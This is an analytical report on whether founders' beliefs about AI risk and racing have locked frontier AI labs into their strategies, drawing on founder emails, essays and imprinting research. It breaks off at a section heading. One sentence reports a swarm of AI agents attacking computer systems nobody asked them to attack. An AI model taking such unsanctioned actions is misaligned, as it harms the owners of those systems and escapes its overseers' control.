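# Founder worldviews and strategic lock-in at frontier AI developers

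## What does it mean for a founder's beliefs to be locked in?

Frontier developers, or frontier labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Many of their founders had firm views about how dangerous AI could become, and gave those views as a reason for starting a company. In September 2026 one of these founders, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three other founders, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, backed the essay within nine hours.

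Their companies kept releasing new models. On 9 November, Amodei's company, Anthropic, released stronger versions of its leading models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes their gains in coding and reasoning. OpenAI and Google also had new models out by 26 November, when *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) compared the latest releases on a set of professional tasks.

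This is not a flat contradiction, because Amodei had written that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. Still, an outsider cannot easily tell why a lab in this position carries on. Its original plan may still be good, carrying on may simply be profitable, or the company may be locked in, meaning it has lost the ability to do anything else.

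### The companies and who leads them

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Brain research team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab as senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

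Altman founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation in December 2015 with Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others, and he still leads it. People from OpenAI later started two of the other labs. Seven former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela. Musk founded xAI, now called SpaceXAI, in 2023 and still heads it.

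Mark Zuckerberg and fellow students started Meta in 2004 as Facebook, a social network, and it opened an AI research lab only in 2013. Zuckerberg is still chief executive. Its founders didn't start the company because of a view about AI risk, so it serves as a rough comparison for the labs whose founders did have such a view.

### Drift, lock-in and the terms around them

A founding thesis is the argument a company's founders gave for starting it. At most of these labs, it concerns the risks of AI and the competition to build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated Anthropic's thesis that a careful company at the frontier can make the whole industry safer, because rivals will match its practices to win the same recruits and customers. Amodei calls this the "race to the top".

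Imprinting occurs when an organisation takes on features of its founding period and keeps them after conditions change. Sociologists have studied it since 1965. For example, a lab whose founders came from universities might still hire and promote like a university department when it has thousands of staff and a stock market listing. That could be harmless or even useful.

Strategic lock-in occurs when a company keeps to a strategy, even when evidence counts against it, because changing it has become too difficult or unthinkable. Suppose a lab joined the race because it expected a reckless rival to win otherwise. If the rival shuts down and the lab keeps racing because its staff joined to race and its managers cannot picture another plan, the lab is locked in. Course correction is the healthy alternative, a deliberate change of strategy in response to new evidence. A lab would be correcting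 course if it stopped trying to lead because it found that its releases sped up its rivals more than its example made them careful.

The opposite failure is mission drift, a gradual departure from a founding purpose, usually under commercial pressure. OpenAI is the standard example. It started on donations, then set up for-profit subsidiaries to raise capital, and later turned its for-profit arm into a more conventional company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes its account of how drift works from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by abandoning its ethical commitments. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan, but no single vote would decide the outcome, so nobody feels responsible and many sell. Directors who expect this abandon the commitments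 themselves to keep the share price up and deter the bidder.

The chapter argues that AI labs have guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened ordinary shareholders, but they also gave stakes in future profits to employees and large technology companies whose talent and computing power they needed. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and expects them to push both labs towards profit. If that is right, a lab could stop following its founding thesis even while its founders stayed in charge and kept repeating it.

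Drift and lock-in may look the same from outside, because a lab will train the next model whether it has forgotten its mission or cannot revise it.

### Two legal devices

In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who run the company for the shareholders' benefit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law also weigh a stated public purpose. Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, requires these directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its charter. The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

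This duty binds directors only loosely. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce it. Shareholders can, but courts seldom second-guess directors who decided carefully and without a conflict of interest. In practice, a public benefit corporation's directors are allowed to put safety ahead of profit but are hardly ever compelled to. That permission still has some value. Nolan reported that Jeff Dean, who left Google in August 2026 to start his own public benefit corporation, said that being outside a public company left room for decisions that were not purely in a company's financial interest.

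A dual-class share structure gives some holders, often the founders, shares with far more votes than ordinary shares. Suppose a founder owns ten of a company's 100 shares. If each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one, the founder has 100 votes against 90 and can outvote all the other shareholders combined with a tenth of the equity.

Hart and Zingales list dual-class shares among the remedies for drift, because a founder with a majority of the votes can turn away an unscrupulous bidder. But that founder can also turn away everybody else, including people who have noticed that the founding thesis no longer fits the facts. It may be impossible to protect a mission from shareholders without also giving some protection to a mistaken view of how to pursue it.

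### Beliefs, strategies and commitments

Arguments about whether a founder's "views" have changed tend to conflate beliefs, strategies and commitments, which can change separately. A belief is a claim about the world, such as "others will build frontier AI anyway." A strategy is a plan based on that belief, such as "we must be at the frontier." A commitment is a limit on the strategy, such as "we will stop if our models fail their tests." A pause commitment is a company's published promise to stop training or releasing models that do not meet stated safety conditions.

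Amodei's November essay contains a belief, a strategy and commitments. The belief is that nobody can feasibly stop AI development, and that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. The strategy is the race to the top, which Amodei says works better for the company in the lead. The commitments are that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, and that it has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.

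A founder's belief that rivals will keep going does not settle what the founder's own company should do, and the step from one to the other usually gets too little support. In July 2026 more than a thousand people in the industry signed a letter asking the American government for a way to slow AI down, and conceded that no company or country would slow down alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a blunt reply from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "They could just stop." He could say this even if he accepted everything the letter assumes about rivals. Concluding that "we must be at the frontier" also requires believing that a careful lab at the front does more good by its example than harm by speeding everyone up. Someone who doubted that could share Amodei's view of the competition and still spend a career testing other companies'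 models.

So a founder's beliefs, the lab's strategy and its commitments can each change without the others. In September, Anthropic made a new commitment on outside evaluators, while Amodei maintained that its theory of change had not changed. A lab might drop a pause commitment because keeping it would mean losing its place at the frontier, even though its beliefs and strategy were the same. A strategy might also outlast the belief behind it. If governments agreed on an enforceable limit, "others will build it anyway" would become false, but a lab with customers to serve might well keep building.

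Commitments also differ in how much they limit a company. If a company promises to stop when a model fails a published test, outsiders can check the result. Anthropic's promise to stop if it changed its mind about safe AI takes effect only if the company's own beliefs change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic premise without arguing for it. Without an argument for a premise, it is difficult to say what evidence would overturn it.

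### A test for lock-in

Sticking to a plan is often sensible, so persistence alone proves nothing. It counts as lock-in only if

- (a) relevant evidence has changed,
- (b) the company did not respond, or responded only in words, and
- (c) present incentives alone do not explain why it carried on.

Evidence is relevant if it counts against the belief or the strategy, and alarming news does not always do that. Amodei said he wanted a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face. Someone convinced that careful developers must stay in front can take both as further reasons to stay in front. Evidence against the race to the top would have to be more specific, such as signs that rivals had stopped copying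 the careful company's practices, or that its lead was accelerating the field more than its example was improving it. Founders rarely say in advance what evidence of this kind they would accept, which leaves plenty of room for argument afterwards.

A company goes beyond words when it gives something up, for example by delaying a release, refusing a contract or giving an outsider the right to inspect it. Berkowitz reported that in September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's outside evaluators, who had begun work by November, are a partial answer. It is harder to establish whether the company also slowed down, because nobody can observe the release dates it would otherwise have chosen. A new model in November fits a slower schedule about as well as an unchanged one.

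Incentives are the hardest part of the test, mainly because at a frontier lab they favor the same actions as the founding thesis. A founder who thinks the careful company must lead will try to build the best model, and so will a founder who wants to be rich. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to go public and describing a $30 trillion market. Karpf's argument assumes only that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money", so it applies even if Amodei is sincere.

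Anthropic's computing commitments are large enough to be a serious rival explanation for why it keeps building. The Information's *Anthropic Strikes $13.7 Billion Compute Deal With Trump-Linked Rum Group* (2026) describes a six-year contract worth about $2.3 billion a year. The same outlet counted roughly $517 billion in such agreements over eleven months, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). A company with bills that large needs revenue from new models, so even managers who had never thought about AI risk would keep building.

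Beliefs and incentives also become harder to separate over time. Founders who were sure they had to be at the frontier signed contracts to get there, and those contracts now give them a reason to stay. The word "alone" in the test is meant to settle whether such a reason counts as belief or as money. If a company took on a cost because of its founding thesis, and that cost now keeps it from changing course, the thesis is part of the explanation and lock-in remains possible. The thesis adds nothing to the explanation if any company in the same market position would face the same cost.

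Cases where belief and incentive conflict are the most informative. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He has an interest in saying so, and even if every instance holds up, it would show only that beliefs matter at Anthropic, not that they are locked in. To show lock-in, we would need a company that kept to its founders' plan after the evidence had turned against it and while the plan was losing money. Without such a case, we can compare labs that sell to the same customers but whose founders believed different things. If they all behave alike, incentives probably explain most of their behavior. Because there are only five companies, which also differ in their owners and sources of capital, this comparison can make one explanation more likely but can't settle the question.

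## What did the founders believe about AI risk and racing?

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all afraid of what AI might do, and all of them started companies to build it. Their fears differed, but they got from the fear to the company by much the same argument:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whoever abstains.
2. Who builds it affects how well it turns out.
3. Only those at the frontier have much influence over how it turns out.
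4. So people who worry about AI should build it.

The premises leave out the harm a new competitor might do by speeding everyone up, and the founders knew it. Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent warned Musk that the company might make things worse, and Anthropic's founders raised the problem themselves.

### DeepMind before there was a race

When Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, few researchers were seriously trying to build general-purpose AI, so the founders had no rival to race. But they were already worried about the technology. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, Legg named AI as the number one risk of the century, with engineered pathogens a close second.

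Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Press reports at the time said that the founders had asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, and Hassabis later said that Google had also agreed to keep it out of military hands. The sale gave them computing power that a startup without products could not have afforded. They seem to have believed that a large company could own the lab safely if the contract had the right terms. Others in the field saw the sale as putting the world's most capable AI lab under the control of one very rich company.

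### OpenAI as an answer to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. A month later he proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology whenever it was not obvious which use would be good for the world.

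These messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles emails released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's public replies to it. Both sides were trying to win the case when they chose what to release, and some passages are still redacted. But the writers didn't expect the public to read their emails, so the emails are better evidence of what they believed than press releases are.

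OpenAI's public launch statement, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), was milder and did not mention Google or a race. It said that once human-level AI came within reach, "it'll be important to have a leading research institution" that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The word "leading" implies that this institution would need to be at the frontier.

Musk privately feared DeepMind. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why they had created OpenAI. The theory, Brockman told a *Wired* fact-checker, was that many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep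 any one bad actor in check.

In 2017, less than two years after OpenAI's launch, the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted majority equity and initial control. Sutskever and Brockman objected in a joint email that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). They wrote that Musk feared Hassabis could become such a dictator, so it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become one. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and admitted that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their own decisions.

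The need for money came largely from the third premise. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that OpenAI had to have the best AI results each year to be in the business of building safe AGI. That meant going from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible, then increasing the hardware budget exponentially each year. He guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware in total. Donors had given far less. Musk concluded in early 2018 that only Tesla, his car company, could fund a counterweight to Google, and he left OpenAI's board that February. By December he put OpenAI's chance of mattering at zero without a dramatic change. "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis," he wrote, according to Tech Emails, an archive of the trial exhibits that gives the line without redactions.

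OpenAI created its for-profit arm three months later. These emails suggest that the founding thesis helped cause OpenAI's mission drift. Founders who believe they have to be at the frontier need a way to pay for it, and a charity could not provide one.

### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. The Charter repeats the premise about the frontier almost word for word, stating that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also makes a promise that no other frontier developer has made in this form. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

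The promise fits the private emails of the time. Brockman had written to Musk that January that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a race that stayed close to the end. The promise also follows from the founders' argument. If what matters is that a careful group builds AGI, a second careful group close behind the first adds little but danger.

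But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be as little as one to two years away. If OpenAI's leaders had thought Anthropic was safety-minded and had a better-than-even chance of building such AI in that time, the Charter would have committed them to stop competing with Anthropic and help it. The Charter doesn't require them to make either judgment, and a company in a close race has a strong incentive not to.

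Altman's more recent statement is looser. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say what would trigger such a period, and he doesn't repeat the promise to stop competing. Not For Private Gain, a campaign over OpenAI's change of legal structure, treats the original promise, like the rest of the Charter, as surviving the change.

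### Anthropic and the careless builder

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which had itself been started out of worry about AI. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that two realisations led them to leave. One was that models would keep improving as they got bigger, with large effects on the economy and national security. On his account, OpenAI's leaders mostly agreed about that. The other was that such an important technology had to be built well, which was difficult because "we grow them more than we build them" and so cannot predict how the models will behave. The group, he said, did not trust OpenAI to take enough care. This is one side's account of a dispute, given years later, when the two companies were direct competitors.

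Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest statement of the thesis from the company's early years. Its case for working at the frontier is mostly about research. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers without such systems can't study those dangers. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety techniques change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who have them can prove it.

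Anthropic acknowledged that safety research on frontier models might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying obsolete systems. It called this a balancing act. It also said it might prefer progress slow enough to spread the transition over centuries, but had to plan for the future it expected, even if it hoped for a different one. Altman had made the same argument less carefully in a 2015 email.

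In the essay, Anthropic said its role depended on how hard it is to make AI safe, and described three possibilities. If safety is easy, existing techniques are almost enough and the main dangers are misuse and upheaval. If it is hard but solvable, a careful lab can find safe methods and spread them. If it is practically impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job is to collect the evidence and warn others. Anthropic said it should act as though the worst case were possible until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

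### Musk's return

Musk announced xAI in July 2023, a few months after signing an open letter that asked labs to pause. He said he would stop superintelligence from being developed if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way. He wanted an AI that was as curious as possible about the universe, because he thought it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. He also accused the existing labs of training their models to be politically correct, which he thought amounted to teaching them to lie, and he presented xAI as a third option beside Google and the OpenAI and Microsoft partnership.

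Eight years earlier Musk had helped to start OpenAI because he didn't trust Google, and now he didn't trust OpenAI either. In a post that Fortune (2024) quoted, OpenAI's remaining founders complained that he had "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us". It is hard to separate Musk's worry about who controls AI from his wish to control it himself, and Sutskever and Brockman had the same difficulty in 2017.

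### Different fears, different reasons to stop

The founders' fears matter to lock-in because each fear implies different evidence that should change the plan. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they feared that one company would control AI. At least five companies now train models at or near the frontier, so that reason mostly no longer applies. Altman has since broadened his concern, and in his 2026 principles he warns against power in the hands of "a small handful of companies", a group that includes OpenAI.

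The fear of authoritarian states is harder to address, since an agreement among American companies wouldn't bind those states. It came up as early as July 2017, when Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plan to lead in AI and wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit to an eventual government project.

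Anthropic's founders worried more about careless rivals, so the evidence that matters most for their plan is whether those rivals are becoming more careful.

### What supports the premises

The founders were right that AI would improve quickly. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That progress makes it more plausible that somebody would have built powerful AI anyway, but much of the evidence for that premise comes from companies whose founders acted on it. Altman could point to Google in 2015, and a founder today can also point to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which exist because their founders accepted the premise.

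The premise could also mean either that somebody will build powerful AI eventually, which is hard to deny if it is possible at all, or that somebody else will build it about as soon. The founders' argument depends on the second, stronger claim, because a delay of several years could give safety research and governments time to catch up.

How much it matters who builds advanced AI depends on which of Anthropic's three possibilities is true. If nobody can make it safe, a careful builder does no better than a careless one. If safety is easy, the builder's character matters mainly because it affects how people use the technology, and there is some evidence that it does. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) recounts how the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its contractual ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department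 labelled it a supply-chain risk. A different company might well have agreed. But the founders' argument depends most on the middle possibility, in which care during development prevents a catastrophe, and nobody has yet seen that happen.

Anthropic's own early work gives some reason to doubt the premise about influence. By 2023 its researchers had made real progress in interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, and *Core views* reports that much of this success came on small language models. Researchers can run experiments like these without working at a frontier company. Other work does need access to the largest models, but an outside evaluator with an employee's permissions has much of that access without building the models.

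The other way a lab can influence its competitors is by example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both adopted safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to how capable a model is. Dubach warns that the labs may have arrived at similar policies separately because they faced similar pressure from regulators. In notes on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak made the more basic complaint that Anthropic didn't explain why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, or how its founders, staff and funders would resist their large incentives to accelerate.

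### Did the careful entrants speed up the race?

In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish most of its research might "increase the risk to the world". Sutskever replied that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building AI, but this did not address competition. Two years later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that a lab which published openly but could not keep up with Google might be "making things worse", since Google could copy every advance and apply it at a larger scale.

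The best version of the objection is that rivals will copy whatever puts a careful lab ahead. The lab wants a lead so that it will have time to make its models safe. To get one, it has to show that some method works, and its rivals then use the method too. The lead disappears, and everybody reaches dangerous capabilities sooner than they otherwise would have.

The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that after OpenAI built GPT-2, an early language model, Amodei argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, which would give it a lead it could use to work on safety. For GPT-3, Hao writes, he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. *Core views* confirms that the team that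 later founded Anthropic led the work on GPT-3.

According to Hao, DeepMind put more resources into language models in response to GPT-3. At Google, head of research Jeff Dean urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but executives did not act on this until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Meta's leaders also waited until then. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received a billion dollars for such a project before someone had shown what it was good for. Hao concludes that nobody else, even in Silicon Valley, was ready to spend on this scale until ChatGPT.

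The founders reply that the delay would have been short. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017, and computing was getting cheaper every year. Anthropic can also point to restraint. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and it generally does not publish research that makes models more capable. But it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so its rivals' progress helped determine how long it waited.

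Hao's evidence counts heavily against the strong reading of the first premise, at least for the years before ChatGPT. Several companies had the money and the talent to build large language models, and their leaders chose not to. The case against Anthropic as a company is weaker, because the boom had already begun when it released Claude in 2023. The case against xAI, which came later, is weaker still. But nobody can know how the decade would have gone without OpenAI, so any figure for the years lost is a guess. Governments and researchers also might not have used the extra years well.

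Even if each founder's reply is correct, the objection may still apply to the founders collectively. Suppose four groups could each build the next model, and losing any one of them would delay it by a month at most. Each group could truthfully say that dropping out would change almost nothing, but if all four dropped out, the delay might be years. States that distrust each other may be unable to arrange this, but Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Amodei had all been involved with the same small nonprofit.

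### The argument in January 2026

Five years after Anthropic's founding, Amodei (2026) described the arrival of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop when AI had so much economic and military value and there was no way to enforce an agreement. Quartz summarized the essay's thesis as the prize being too attractive for anyone in the race to slow down.

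Anthropic's case for being at the frontier had changed since 2023, when *Core views* based it on the needs of safety research and named no hostile country. Much of the argument was now about China and other autocracies. Amodei was also less confident that setting a good example would be enough. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* quotes a passage in which Amodei expected the commercial race to make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the risk that AI systems act against human wishes, and wrote that "the only solution is legislation".

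He wanted legislation to start with rules that make companies disclose their safety practices. He thought much stronger measures would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". In 2023 Anthropic had said that it should assume the worst case until the evidence ruled it out. That standard concerned Anthropic's own conduct, while his concerns laws that bind everybody, including people who doubt the risks. Still, Mowshowitz quotes a critic, Harlan Stewart, who thinks the burden of proof has been reversed, so that others must show the technology is unsafe instead of its builders having to show it is safe. Mowshowitz himself reads the end of the essay as a renewed commitment to racing, which he thinks should surprise nobody who had followed Anthropic.

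Some months before he called for a slower pace, Amodei proposed that democracies refuse to sell advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China and use the resulting lead to build powerful AI more carefully. According to Hao, he had recommended a similar strategy inside OpenAI in 2019, with other companies as the rivals instead of China, and the lead OpenAI gained then did not last.

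## How do founding conditions persist in organisations?

If Hao's account is right, Amodei proposed much the same plan in 2019 and in 2026. People often hold on to an idea for that long, but it is less obvious why a company would when most of its staff joined later and took no part in the original argument. Research on imprinting addresses this question more generally, mostly in ordinary businesses such as chip makers and camera companies.

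### Why organisations of one era look alike

The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe noticed that organisations of the same type tend to date from the same period and to remain similar long afterwards. He explained why in a 1965 essay, part of which he republished as *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986). Founders can only use the laws, skills, labour markets and sources of money that exist when they start. Once these make a new kind of organisation possible, people who have a use for it set up many within a short time, all with the same basic structure.

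One of Stinchcombe's examples was the building trade. Before the industrial revolution, builders in European cities worked through specialised crafts, subcontractors and a contract with the customer. This arrangement required towns dense enough to keep specialists busy, guilds to train them, courts to enforce contracts, and workers free to move between employers. Builders still worked in much the same way when Stinchcombe was writing, long after factories had reorganised most other production.

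He gave three reasons why a structure might outlast the period that produced it:

- It may still be the best way to do the job.
- Tradition, ideology and people with a stake in the structure may protect it.
- The organisation may have no competitor good enough to displace it.

If builders kept their crafts because crafts suit building, their persistence isn't a problem. But an outsider who sees only that a feature has lasted can't tell whether it lasted because it suits the work or because somebody's job depends on it.

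Frontier labs compete hard for customers and staff, so weak competition probably doesn't explain why their habits survive. But competition removes practices that lose money, and a lab could be wrong about whether its presence at the frontier makes the world safer and still sell many subscriptions. Competition would not correct that mistake.

### What counts as an imprint

Stinchcombe didn't use the word "imprinting". Later researchers borrowed it from biology, where it describes how a newly hatched gosling learns to follow the first moving thing it sees. In 2013 Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the research on the idea and proposed a definition, which *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting* (Favero, Finotto and Moretti, 2016) quotes in full. Under this definition, an organisation goes through "a brief period of susceptibility", or sensitive period, when it takes on characteristics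 that reflect its surroundings. These characteristics then persist "despite significant environmental changes".

Under this definition, a habit that a company picks up gradually over twenty years isn't an imprint, and neither is one that has lasted only because nothing around it has changed. Marquis and Tilcsik allow for more than one sensitive period, since an organisation can become open to influence again during a later transition. DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 and its merger with Google Brain in 2023 would both qualify as such transitions. Allowing for several sensitive periods is realistic, but it makes the idea harder to test. A fast-growing company is nearly always in some kind of transition, so a researcher can usually find one close to the origin of whatever feature needs explaining.

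Path dependence is easy to confuse with imprinting. In path dependence, early and perhaps accidental events start a sequence in which each step makes the next more likely. For example, typists learned the QWERTY keyboard, so manufacturers produced it, so more typists learned it. An imprint needs no such sequence and may last simply because nobody has reconsidered it. The difference affects what a company would have to do to change. Anthropic's computing contracts are closer to path dependence, since the company would still owe money under them if its leaders changed their minds. A good argument might be enough to change a lab whose only obstacle is an old assumption.

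A cohort effect is a difference between groups of organisations that started at different times. For example, labs that opened after ChatGPT might all have sold products early because investors had come to expect it. Imprinting can cause a cohort effect, but so can an event that affects every young company some years after its founding. A single organisation can also carry an imprint that its contemporaries lack. OpenAI, for instance, may carry one from its start as a nonprofit.

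### Strategies in the chip industry

Warren Boeker looked for imprints in business strategy in a 1989 study of semiconductor companies. Some had started as first movers, which try to bring each new product to market before anyone else, and some as low-cost producers. Boeker concluded that a company's founding circumstances shaped its first strategy by creating agreement inside the company about how to compete. Later conditions affected whether the strategy lasted.

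According to Favero and colleagues' summary, companies that started with a single, narrow strategy found it difficult to change later. How long the strategy lasted depended partly on how much of the company the founding managers still owned and on which department the strategy had made influential. A first mover relies on its research department and a low-cost producer on its manufacturing managers, and these people have reason to defend the strategy that made them important. Boeker's result partly supports Stinchcombe's remark about vested interests. At a frontier lab, those who train the largest models would presumably lose the most from a change of strategy, although that is an extrapolation from chip makers.

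Holbrook, Cohen and colleagues (2000) compared four early entrants to the semiconductor industry: Sprague Electric, Motorola, Shockley Semiconductor Laboratories and Fairchild Semiconductor. They trace the companies' very different behaviour and performance to their different origins, which had lasting effects because the companies were limited in how far they could change. The era can't be the whole explanation, since all four entered the industry when it was young. Fairchild's founders had even worked at Shockley, much as Anthropic's had worked at OpenAI. But with only four companies, a researcher can match almost any difference in outcome to some difference in origin.

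### What happened when companies changed their founders' blueprints

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies had a much larger sample and studied companies about as old as the AI labs are now. In 1994 and 1995 its researchers began visiting technology companies in Silicon Valley that had at least ten employees and were, with a few exceptions, no more than ten years old. They asked a founder of each company whether they had started with an organisational model or "blueprint" in mind, and asked the current chief executive about the company at present.

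The founders' answers differed on three dimensions: why employees would stay, how the company would choose them, and how it would coordinate their work. A little over half of the founders described one of five combinations, out of 36 possible.

| Blueprint | Why people stay | How the company chooses them | How it coordinates their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional norms |
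| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | Fit with colleagues | Colleagues and culture |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures |
| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for the task | Direct supervision |

*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) uses yearly staff turnover figures for 101 of these companies from 1991 to 1995. On average, about 13% of employees left each year. Turnover was higher at companies whose chief executive described a different blueprint from the founder's, and it rose with the number of dimensions on which the two blueprints differed.

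Baron and colleagues estimate that annual turnover was about four percentage points higher at companies that changed all three dimensions of their blueprint than at companies that changed none, which seems too low. Their equation predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the estimated effect without first adding the baseline. With the baseline included, the equation predicts annual turnover of about 7% at a company that kept its blueprint and about 21% at one that changed all three dimensions. The effect remained after they controlled for factors such as the company's age, size and industry.

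The employees who left tended to be the longest-serving, a pattern Baron and colleagues call "old guard disenchantment". Revenue then grew more slowly at companies with high turnover. Turnover also depended on the direction of the change, with staff leaving in large numbers when a company gave up the star or commitment blueprint or moved towards bureaucracy or autocracy.

After Baron and colleagues controlled for changes in the blueprint, a new chief executive had no clear effect on employee turnover. If anything, changing the blueprint led more employees to leave when the first chief executive was still in charge. Baron and colleagues suggest that employees resent a broken promise more when the person who made it breaks it. The statistical support for this is weak, but if it is true, a founder who wants to correct a company's course may lose more employees than a successor would.

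*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) followed 154 of the companies until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. At any given time, a company that had changed its blueprint was about three times as likely to fail as one that had not. Hiring an outsider as chief executive had no noticeable effect on survival. No company that began with the commitment blueprint failed, but there were only eleven of them.

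Hannan and colleagues also tracked 42 companies that went public. Those that had changed their blueprint without bringing in an outside chief executive grew about 5% a month more slowly in market value, which compounds to a nearly sixfold gap over three years. A changed blueprint made no significant difference to a company's chances of going public.

The threefold difference rests on only 28 failures, and trouble may have caused some of the changes, since managers of a struggling company are likely to try something new before it fails. Hannan and colleagues looked for factors that predicted a change of blueprint and found none beyond industry, revenue and age, which they had already taken into account. That reduces this concern, but they could not establish when each company had changed.

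In the same data, the founder and the chief executive fell into the same category in 94 of 156 companies, or 60%. This figure overstates stability, because companies that fit none of the five blueprints share one leftover category and can change a lot without leaving it. When each dimension is counted separately, 49% of companies had departed from their founder's blueprint on at least one, typically within about six years.

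Companies still run by a founder changed less. In the turnover study, 57% of them had kept the blueprint on every dimension, against 23% of those with another chief executive. Founders may protect what they built, but investors who wanted something different may also have begun by replacing the founder.

### Polaroid and the money in film

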